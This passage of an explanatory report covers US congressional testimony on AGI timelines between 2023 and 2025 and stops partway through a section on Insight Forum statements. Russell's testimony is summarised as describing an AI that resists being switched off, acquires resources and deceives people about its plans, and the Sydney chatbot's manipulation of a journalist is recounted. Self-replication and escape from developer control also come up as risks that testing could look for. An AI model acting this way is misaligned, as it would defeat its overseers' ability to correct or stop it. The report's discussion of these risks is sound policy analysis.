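# Insider and whistleblower testimony to Congress on AGI timelines, 2023–2025

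## What AGI means, how congressional hearings work and who testified

Between 2023 and 2025, executives, former employees and one former board member of leading American AI companies told committees of the US Congress that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be only a few years away. AGI is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive work. Some witnesses ran companies that were trying to build it. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of its rival Anthropic, which he founded with Jack Clark and others. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had worked on its technical staff, had both left the company before testifying.

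People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A legislature that believes a short timeline has reason to act before the evidence is in, but if the forecast is wrong, it may burden an industry needlessly. Members of Congress could not test these forecasts themselves, so it mattered a good deal exactly what a witness had forecast and who the witness was.

### The definitions

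The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, a public statement of the company's principles, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because a system must run without much supervision and do better than people rather than match them. It is also based on paid work rather than intelligence. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, quoted the charter to senators and then paraphrased it as systems that act on their own for long periods and "do most jobs that humans can do". The paraphrase is slightly weaker, since a system could do a job without outperforming the person who does it now.

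OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, but used the term "AGI" without defining it.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told the Senate that AGI is "AI that is roughly as smart as a human". She "loosely" defined the next step up, artificial superintelligence (ASI), as a system far smarter or more capable than any human. She acknowledged that experts disagree about both terms, but argued that policy does not need a perfect definition because billions of dollars and thousands of talented people are already going into machines that can do a growing share of human tasks. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to settle the vocabulary before preparing for anything, but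 it is less help in checking a few years later whether the forecast came true.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wrote of "human levels of broad cognitive competence" instead of "AGI" in the summary of his statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he dislikes the term AGI and listed the properties of powerful AI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, a mouse and an internet connection, and do it better than the most capable humans. It could work on a task on its own for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run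 millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeated the whole definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026.

Officials and legislators in Washington got shorter definitions. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI as having abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, but left the millions of copies and the superhuman speed out of its list of properties. Three months later Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee that powerful AI meant "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", and added the image of the country of geniuses. A member who had read nothing else would have struggled to say what would prove a forecast of powerful AI wrong.

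Whether a forecast of AGI was right can depend on the definition used. Suppose a witness in 2024 forecast AGI by the end of 2027, and by then a system can do office work about as well as a competent professional. It drafts contracts, writes software and keeps accounts for days with little help, but it makes no Nobel-level discoveries and cannot do physical work such as nursing or plumbing. The forecast would be right under Toner's definition but wrong under the charter's, because the system matches people instead of outperforming them and because so much paid work is physical. It would also be wrong under Amodei's list, because the system is nowhere near the level of a Nobel winner in most fields. If the witness had used Clark's opening phrase instead of "AGI", the forecast would probably have come true.

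Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a policy paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites forecasts of 2026 for a weaker form of AGI that could replace much of the mental work people do at a computer. It cites a forecast of 2030 for a "strong" form, which includes robots that can assemble a car from written instructions.

### How a hearing works

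Witnesses can testify only if a committee invites them, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of short guides by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter. On most committees, Senate rules entitle minority-party members to call their own witnesses for at least one day, but they seldom invoke the rule formally because the two sides tend to agree on a list informally. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold one view, and they may include a celebrity to attract the press. A panel on which every witness expects AGI soon is therefore weak evidence that most experts do.

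If someone declines an invitation to testify, a standing committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, which is an order to appear. The committee's rules set out who must approve it. Most people accept voluntarily, because testifying is a chance to publicise their views.

Most Senate committees require witnesses to file a written statement at least a day ahead, and the Congressional Research Service notes that committees seldom limit its length. Witnesses then normally give a brief summary aloud. The written version can contain much more. Clark's 2025 filing, for example, consists of a short statement followed by a much longer addendum on chip exports, model testing, energy and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Toner put the quotations that support her account of insiders' fears in a footnote, where a listener in the room would have missed them. The written and spoken versions together give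 a better sense of how firmly a witness held a forecast than either does alone.

Any senator may administer an oath. Most committees use one for investigations and confirmations but rarely at hearings on possible legislation. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the first of these AI hearings, nevertheless swore in Altman and the other witnesses in May 2023. The oath applies to what a witness knows or sincerely believes, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong doesn't break it. An oath is therefore a reason to put more trust in testimony about what happened inside a company, but not in a predicted timeline.

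Members then question the witnesses, usually in short rounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have also adopted five-minute rounds. Staff often draft the questions. A member who spends two minutes establishing what a witness means by AGI has only three left for the subject they came to ask about, so it is tempting to accept the witness's predicted date without asking for a definition.

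After a hearing, senators often send witnesses further written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. Witnesses have time to check facts and consult lawyers before replying, which makes these answers more exact than those given at the hearing.

Most Senate committees need only one senator present to take testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's checklist for staff. "Congress heard" can therefore mean that only the chair, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) and a few colleagues passing between meetings heard the testimony.

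The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) states that no rule requires a committee to draft a bill from testimony, or to advance one after a hearing. A subcommittee can summon witnesses, build a public record and suggest legislation, but it cannot make law. In the Senate, the full committee has to send a bill to the floor, both chambers have to pass it, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The Senate Judiciary hearings titled "Oversight of AI" were closer to legislative hearings of the kind a committee holds early, to gather material for a possible bill. Oversight in the strict sense means supervising the executive branch.

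### Why the committee matters

Each committee has its own jurisdiction, which shapes what members ask and what witnesses stress. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals with legal questions about technology and social media platforms, including privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 and 2024, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as ranking member. An AGI forecast presented to this subcommittee leads naturally to questions about liability, licensing and the rights of employees who speak up.

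Senate Commerce has a broader and more commercial remit, covering interstate commerce, communications, consumer protection, and science and technology policy. It also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurements. Testimony to the committee that AGI could arrive soon bears on standards, data centres, research and the strength of American industry.

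The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates China's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States. It can recommend policy but cannot write or advance bills. The committee considers AGI as a technology that one country may build before the other.

The written statements show witnesses adapting to the committee they addressed. Before the Judiciary subcommittee in 2024, Toner asked for transparency rules, independent audits, clearer liability and protection for whistleblowers. She left China to a closing note, where she argued that competition with Beijing was a weaker case against regulation than it first appears. Clark opened before the Select Committee in 2025 by claiming that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI. He then said that winning would not be enough without safety, and his first recommendation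 was to keep and strengthen controls on chip exports to China. These differences don't imply that either witness was insincere, but they do mean that a single appearance is a poor guide to everything a witness thinks.

### Who testified

Serving executives such as Altman, Amodei and Clark know the most about what is coming next because they can see unreleased models, internal test results and spending plans. They also have the most money at stake. A short timeline makes a company more attractive to investors and recruits, and Toner told senators that AI companies are under enormous pressure to raise capital and move fast. Testimony can also directly serve a company's commercial interests. Clark, for example, urged the government to make it easier for federal agencies to buy AI, and described models that Anthropic had built for national security customers. But an executive who warns of danger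 also invites regulation, which can hurt the company. Amodei has acknowledged the problem of self-interest, writing that companies which dwell on AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists".

Toner's testimony helps in judging whether the forecasts are just salesmanship, because she had seen an AI company from the inside and no longer held a post there. She testified that outsiders often dismiss AGI as a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers in the companies treat it as "an entirely serious goal". That is a reason to think they believe it, but whether they are right is a separate question. She also said there was no agreed scientific method for measuring how fast the field is approaching AGI. Insiders see new systems sooner than anyone else, but they have no special way of predicting when later ones will arrive.

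Former staff and board members can speak more freely, at least in principle. They know how a company made decisions while they were there, though what they saw depended on their job. Toner spent about two and a half years on OpenAI's board, until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Saunders spent three years on the technical staff and could describe security weaknesses that a director might never hear about. But what former insiders know becomes outdated. By September 2024, Toner had been off the board for ten months, a long time in this industry.

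Some witnesses had something to lose by speaking out. Saunders attached to his testimony a public letter, signed by current and former AI company employees, that objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with financial benefits those critics had already earned. People who leave a company may also have a grievance, want vindication or be starting a career in policy, so it is sensible to take those interests into account too.

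The press often calls insiders who testify whistleblowers, and an opinion piece in TIME used the word for the witnesses at the September 2024 hearing. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger against the company's wishes. Most of the insiders who testified were not whistleblowers in the legal sense, partly because existing protections mainly cover reports of illegal conduct. "Insider" is the safer word for anyone who works or has worked at an AI company or sat on its board.

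Outside experts, including Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims, work mainly from published research and the behaviour of released systems, so they can miss what a company has not yet announced. But their income does not usually depend on selling the next model, and they can call a forecast premature or irrelevant without contradicting an employer. Their reputations are still tied to their public positions, so academics who have warned of a danger for years and long-standing sceptics both have some stake in being proved right.

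People move between these groups. Clark (2018) told a House panel that he was strategy and communications director at OpenAI, which then described itself as a non-profit research company. Seven years later he testified again, as a co-founder of a competitor. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives Toner's post at Georgetown University and David Evan Harris's posts in California. It omits Toner's connection to OpenAI and Harris's earlier work on responsible AI at Meta.

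### The hearings

- **16 May 2023**, Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) and Gary Marcus (New York University).
- **25 July 2023**, the same subcommittee: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley).
- **17 September 2024**, the same subcommittee: Helen Toner (formerly OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly Meta).
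- **7 May 2025**, House Judiciary subcommittee responsible for courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet: Helen Toner, among others.
- **8 May 2025**, Senate Commerce Committee: Sam Altman, with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave.
- **25 June 2025**, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party: Jack Clark (Anthropic), with two outside policy experts.

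## The 2023 Senate hearings with AI company chiefs and scientists

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two months after it released GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no date for AGI. When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a time range for a specific danger involving biological weapons, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave one for human-level AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, treated the two ranges as if they referred to the same thing.

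### Altman in May

No senator asked Altman when AGI would arrive, and he didn't volunteer a date, but *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records two remarks that touched on timing. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, told him she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that the models available then didn't need one. He wanted licensing as the technology approached AGI, and added that "this may take a long time, I'm not sure". Near the end of the hearing, he said members had been right to spend most of their time on current risks but should also discuss how to deal with more capable systems. He was "not sure how far away that is, but maybe not, not super far". Blumenthal agreed that the danger was "certainly maybe closer than a lot of people appreciate".

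This barely amounts to a forecast. Altman's answer to Hirono leans towards a long wait and his closing remark towards a short one, but the latter was about "more capable" systems, which need not be AGI. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), is no more specific. It uses the term AGI only to explain OpenAI's mission and its unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business. It describes the models as statistical prediction machines, similar to a phone's auto-complete but much larger and more complex.

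Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since job losses were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs, calling GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" that was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and predicting that the work of the future would be better. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways, but he didn't say what they were.

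Altman asked Congress for more as the hearing went on. His written statement recommended "licensing or registration" for models above a capability threshold, safety standards that outside experts would help to update, and international cooperation, but it didn't mention a new agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked whether an agency should issue licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

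Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to build a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Such a rule doesn't need a timeline, because it applies whenever somebody builds a model that crosses the line, but it does require tests that can show when a model has done so. In July, Amodei told the same subcommittee that the science of such testing was in its infancy.

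Hawley asked about a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But he thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach, because nobody had said what would happen when it ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet.

### Marcus and Montgomery

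Marcus said that, despite the media hype, "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", and he later put it at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He seems to have meant this as an illustration more than an estimate. When Blumenthal asked how soon AI might become self-aware or able to teach itself, Marcus declined to give a date for self-awareness. He said much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in 20, because it depended on methods that nobody had invented yet.

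Marcus had doubts about AGI but was still worried about AI. He asked for a cabinet-level organisation, a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company releases a product to 100 million people, and an agency that could withdraw products afterwards. His reasons were all about systems already in use. Chatbots invented accusations against real people and gave bad medical advice, and outsiders didn't know what data had gone into them. He and Altman could agree on an agency while disagreeing about how close AGI was, because Altman wanted licences mainly for future systems and Marcus wanted reviews for products already on sale.

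Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both of them about the agency. She wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as those affecting elections. She thought existing regulators could start at once, and she didn't want to delay them while Congress designed a new body. Graham was incredulous and told her, "I just don't understand how you could say that you don't need an agency". Montgomery later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialised agency as well.

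Hirono identified the weak point in the proposal from IBM's Montgomery to regulate AI according to its use. A general-purpose system is hard to classify this way because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. This problem gets worse as systems become more general, so the proposal is better suited to a world where AGI is distant. Montgomery made the strongest case for acting on harms that were already happening, and she warned that talk of a future agency could distract from holding companies to account now.

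### How senators replied in May

Senators wanted to act quickly, mostly because of Congress's experience with social media. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin of Illinois and Chris Coons of Delaware, all Democrats, said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. That argument would apply equally if AGI were 50 years away. Hirono was the only senator who took up the term AGI, saying that "by the time we're talking about AGI, we're talking about major harms".

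Hawley opened by asking whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. By the second round he had listed lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections as harms. He doubted an agency would help, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available, but thought they would be too slow to deal with much of the harm because they can take a decade.

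Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that an agency was essential because it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". Blumenthal was open to one but warned that without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". The framework he and Hawley later produced included an independent oversight body and company liability. Kennedy, who was warier, asked the witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone.

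National security came up only briefly. Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, and Altman said this should not be allowed. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, said members had received many classified briefings on AI and that the threats from adversaries were "very real and urgent", but he deferred the subject. Foreign rivals also figured in the discussion of a pause. Blumenthal argued that other countries would not stop, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

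### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Two academics, Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified alongside Amodei in July. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had worked in AI for more than 40 years and co-written the field's standard textbook. The hearing focused more on catastrophe than the one in May. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commends the senators and witnesses in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for discussing existential risks, though it notes that they also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs.

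Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were short-term risks, already present. In the medium term, people could misuse systems that had become better at science and engineering. In the long term, models might threaten humanity as they became truly autonomous.

Amodei spent most of his opening statement on the medium term, particularly biology. He said making a biological weapon involves some steps that a person can't learn from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps. Based on a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing steps, which would enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. He said Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, all of whom found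 the results disquieting.

The forecast covered what AI systems would be able to do, not whether anyone would attack. It also had an end date, which was rare at these hearings. Two to three years from July 2023 meant between July 2025 and July 2026. At the end of the hearing, Amodei urged Congress to aim for restraints by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned that otherwise "we're gonna have a really bad time".

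He extrapolated from a finding that existing tools could fill in "some" of the missing steps to a prediction that future models could fill in all of them. He had to assume that models would keep improving at roughly the same pace, and that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle for would-be attackers, who also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Because the tests were Anthropic's own, senators had to rely largely on his account of them.

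*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* cited an exercise with students at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and gave detailed advice on obtaining them. The researchers concluded that the usual safety training was not enough to stop models from helping people who wanted to cause mass death. The exercise shows that chatbots would give alarming advice, but not that a student could have followed it.

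None of this was a forecast of AGI. A system could coach an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure and still be unable to run a company or do original physics. Russell also described a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers had used to look for poisons. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that they predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Whether Amodei was right about biological weapons therefore would not show how close AGI was.

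He was much vaguer about autonomous systems. He put their risks more than two to three years away, though they "might not be a whole lot more than that". In his final answer, he placed autonomous replication, in which a model spreads copies of itself, an "unspecified period" after the biological risks.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and protect models from theft. He also asked it to require new models to pass tests before release, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. Finally, he asked it to fund research into measurement, saying that without it any system of regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He said new chip factories outside Taiwan would take five to seven years, so on his timeline they would arrive after the dangers he described.

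### Bengio's shorter estimate

Bengio told the subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Recent advances had changed their minds, and they now believed it could come "within a few years, or decades". The short end of that range, "say 5 years", worried him because society would need longer to prepare.

When Blumenthal raised the timeline again during questioning, Bengio stressed how uncertain it was, saying human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away. The early end of his estimate had moved much closer, but he did not say that human-level AI would probably arrive that soon, only that it might.

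Other researchers had made the same shift. Russell quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who used to think AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more and now put it at 5 to 20. Russell also said that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they used to think. This is informal evidence, and researchers who talk to one another can all react to the same surprise. But Bengio was not selling a model and was admitting that he had been wrong, which gives his estimate some credibility. If experts could misjudge the date by decades before ChatGPT, their new estimates should also have wide margins, as Bengio's did.

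He wanted licences for developers, independent audits and a ban on systems with unacceptable risks. He also asked for investment in safety to match what the world spends on making AI more capable. He estimated that the right regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but said some people would break the rules. So he proposed that several allied countries run a network of secure laboratories to work on defences. He argued that the laboratories should be non-profit because their only aim should be to defend humanity. He wanted several countries involved partly in case one of the governments stopped being democratic.

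### Russell on controlling more capable systems

Russell's main question was how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He started from the usual definition of machine intelligence, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People normally supply those objectives, but often specify them badly. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.

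A weak system with a bad objective does limited damage, and its owner can switch it off. A more capable one can work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its objective, and might then act to prevent interference, acquire more resources or deceive people about its plans. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this, and it wouldn't need a body, because software can already send email, buy goods and hire people. Russell cited social media systems that aim for clicks as an early example. He argued that they learn to make users more predictable, and perhaps more extreme, instead of learning what users like.

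Russell thought large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made matters worse. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write in order to persuade, sell, win votes or find a spouse, so a model may pick up these goals too. He gave the example of a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, kept telling a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Nobody could inspect the model to tell whether it had acquired a goal or was only producing the kind of text that people with that goal produce. The Sydney conversation therefore supports only the limited claim Russell made, that models "may be" forming their own objectives.

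He was less convinced than many of his colleagues that AGI was close. He wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce it on their own. The language models of 2023 had no memory beyond the text they were processing, couldn't deliberate for long before answering and still made mistakes in long addition. He thought AGI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world, learning that builds on itself, and planning over long periods. Their timing was very difficult to predict.

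Russell wanted Congress to act anyway, and explained why with a story from nuclear physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it was far better to prepare too early than too late. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how soon a breakthrough will come. Russell's case depends on the claim that preparing too early wastes some money and effort, while preparing too late could be fatal. Someone who expects heavy regulation to delay valuable medicines, or to hand the lead to China, would consider preparing too early much more harmful.

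Russell rejected the claim that AI was too hard to regulate, saying that sandwiches were already subject to far more regulations than AI. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence, so he proposed minimum requirements. Developers would have to show that they could shut down a system and any copies of it. If a system replicated itself or broke into other computers, the developer would have to shut it down, and regulators would remove it from the market. He argued that the threat of losing a product would push companies to understand their systems better.

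### How Blumenthal and Hawley replied in July

Blumenthal accepted the warnings readily. He said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the written testimony reinforced people's nightmares. He wanted an agency that would invest in countermeasures as well as enforce rules. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, leads with his line "AI is here and beware of what it will do".

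But Blumenthal overstated what the witnesses had told him. He said "I think all of you agree" that superhuman AI was not decades away, and that "we're perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for AI that could help with biological weapons, Bengio's range ran to decades, and Russell thought that key ideas were still missing. In the same passage, Blumenthal moved from engineered viruses to an AI that decides by itself to poison Washington's water. Bengio briefly mentioned the uncertainty in his next answer.

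Hawley's main concern was who would own the technology. He said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and described a dystopia in which two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments. He submitted an article for the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.*, about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on the people who did it. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlights his questions on supply chains, offshore jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms.

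Hawley was most engaged by Amodei's testimony on chips. He asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, and concluded that separating American supply chains from China was "absolutely vital". Russell was less alarmed about China's own AI. He had visited the country's main AGI institutions a month earlier and thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat, since Chinese systems at the time were mostly inferior copies. Hawley said the real question about the hearing's warnings in general was "will Congress actually do anything?"

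### Whether the warnings served the companies

Besides attracting investors, an executive's warnings can give a company influence over regulation. If Congress acts on them, the company may help write rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. When Welch asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus described this outcome. He said the rules would achieve little and be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it".

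The senators needed technical help and asked reasonable questions, but those questions also gave the leading company an early say in defining what Congress would regulate. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Ossoff asked him which capabilities a law should cover, and Altman offered to follow up with his office.

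Altman replied that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. He had also agreed that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business by revoking its licence. He told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter him, said that from the next seat "his sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent".

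An executive can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit his company. A licensing threshold that spares small firms today could still block them when they try to catch up. Altman told Booker that having only a few firms at the frontier had some benefits, since there would be fewer to watch, though he also saw dangers in it. IBM had a commercial interest too. It sold AI to businesses, and Montgomery's proposal would have regulated risky uses of AI but not the technology itself.

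Amodei's warnings raised the same difficulty. He said that the open release of ever more powerful models, which anyone can download and modify, was heading down "a very dangerous path". Anthropic kept its own models closed, so limits on open release would have hurt its competitors more. But Bengio, who had championed open source throughout his scientific career, was just as worried, and Russell agreed. Their agreement is the best evidence that the concern was more than a business strategy, though it would be stronger if the subcommittee had invited someone who disagreed. Russell wrote in his testimony that all three July witnesses had signed a public statement that May calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

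The objection therefore weakens Altman's and Amodei's policy advice more than the July forecasts. Altman made no real forecast to discount, and Bengio's estimate didn't depend on any company's claims. Amodei's biological forecast is the hardest to judge, because it combined a plausible danger with test results that his own company held. Congress could have addressed this problem by having outsiders repeat the tests. Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all asked for independent testing or audits in some form.

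## Closed Senate forums and employee disclosures, 2023–2024

AI company insiders also reached Congress outside public hearings. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, invited executives, researchers and campaigners to nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums, one of which dealt with AGI. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed agreements that had discouraged staff from criticising the company after they left, and several senators demanded an explanation. These disclosures contained very little about when AGI would arrive, but they showed how hard it was for people with inside knowledge to speak.

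### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for a technology moving this fast. He cited experts who thought the world could be unrecognisable in a few years (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). He ran the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, moderated the discussions so that experts could challenge one another instead of answering senators in five-minute rounds. More than 150 people took part.

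These discussions were closed to the public, so the available record consists mostly of written statements, the senators' prepared remarks and what participants told reporters afterwards. A written statement shows the position a company wanted on record, but not how its representative responded to disagreement in the room.

Sam Altman and Jack Clark attended the first forum, on 13 September 2023, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and union and civil rights leaders. Outside the room, Schumer said participants had raised "doomsday scenarios", bias and job losses. The working group's list of participants links to written statements from the later forums but none from the first, so there is little public evidence of what Altman or Clark said there about AGI timelines.

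### The forum on long-term risk

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December 2023, covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, whose team studied catastrophic risks. Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had testified in July, were also among the 17 participants. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts who attended any of the forum, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

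In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) described AGI as AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god". He asked how many more breakthroughs stood between large language models and superintelligent AI, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States slowed AGI development. He treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. A senator who took the "digital god" description literally could have dismissed forecasts of AGI within a decade as absurd, although most forecasters meant something far more modest by AGI.

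Schumer then gave each participant 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. In the field's slang, p(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction; p(hope) is the probability of a good outcome. He was asking how dangerous AGI would be, not when it would arrive.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, put his p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, in double digits. He told Miller that the exact figure hardly mattered, since a coin flip and Russian roulette were both unacceptable odds. Russell rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, would depend on what people decided. Hodan Omaar, of the technology think tank ITIF, gave no number but put the risk in roughly the same range as other hypothetical and unproven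 risks. She suggested comparing it with the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole.

Russell said that several participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This was one participant's impression of people he disagreed with. Financial interest can't fully explain participants' views, because Kaplan and Mądry worked for two of the companies with the most at stake, and both submitted statements that treated catastrophic risk as a serious possibility.

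According to Okezue Bell, president of the youth technology group Fidutam, many participants thought AGI was achievable and would come very soon. They argued more about whether it should be the main worry. Some thought dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would also help prevent larger disasters later.

### What the statements said about timing

Kaplan (2023) wrote in Anthropic's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could start "perhaps in the coming decade". He said the systems available then were not an imminent concern, and acknowledged that almost everyone who had ever claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong.

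He based his expectation on the computing power used to train AI models. He wrote that in the mid-2010s researchers noticed that larger systems were consistently more capable, and that the computation used to train the largest ones was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves predictably as a model gets bigger and trains on more data. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to keep scaling up.

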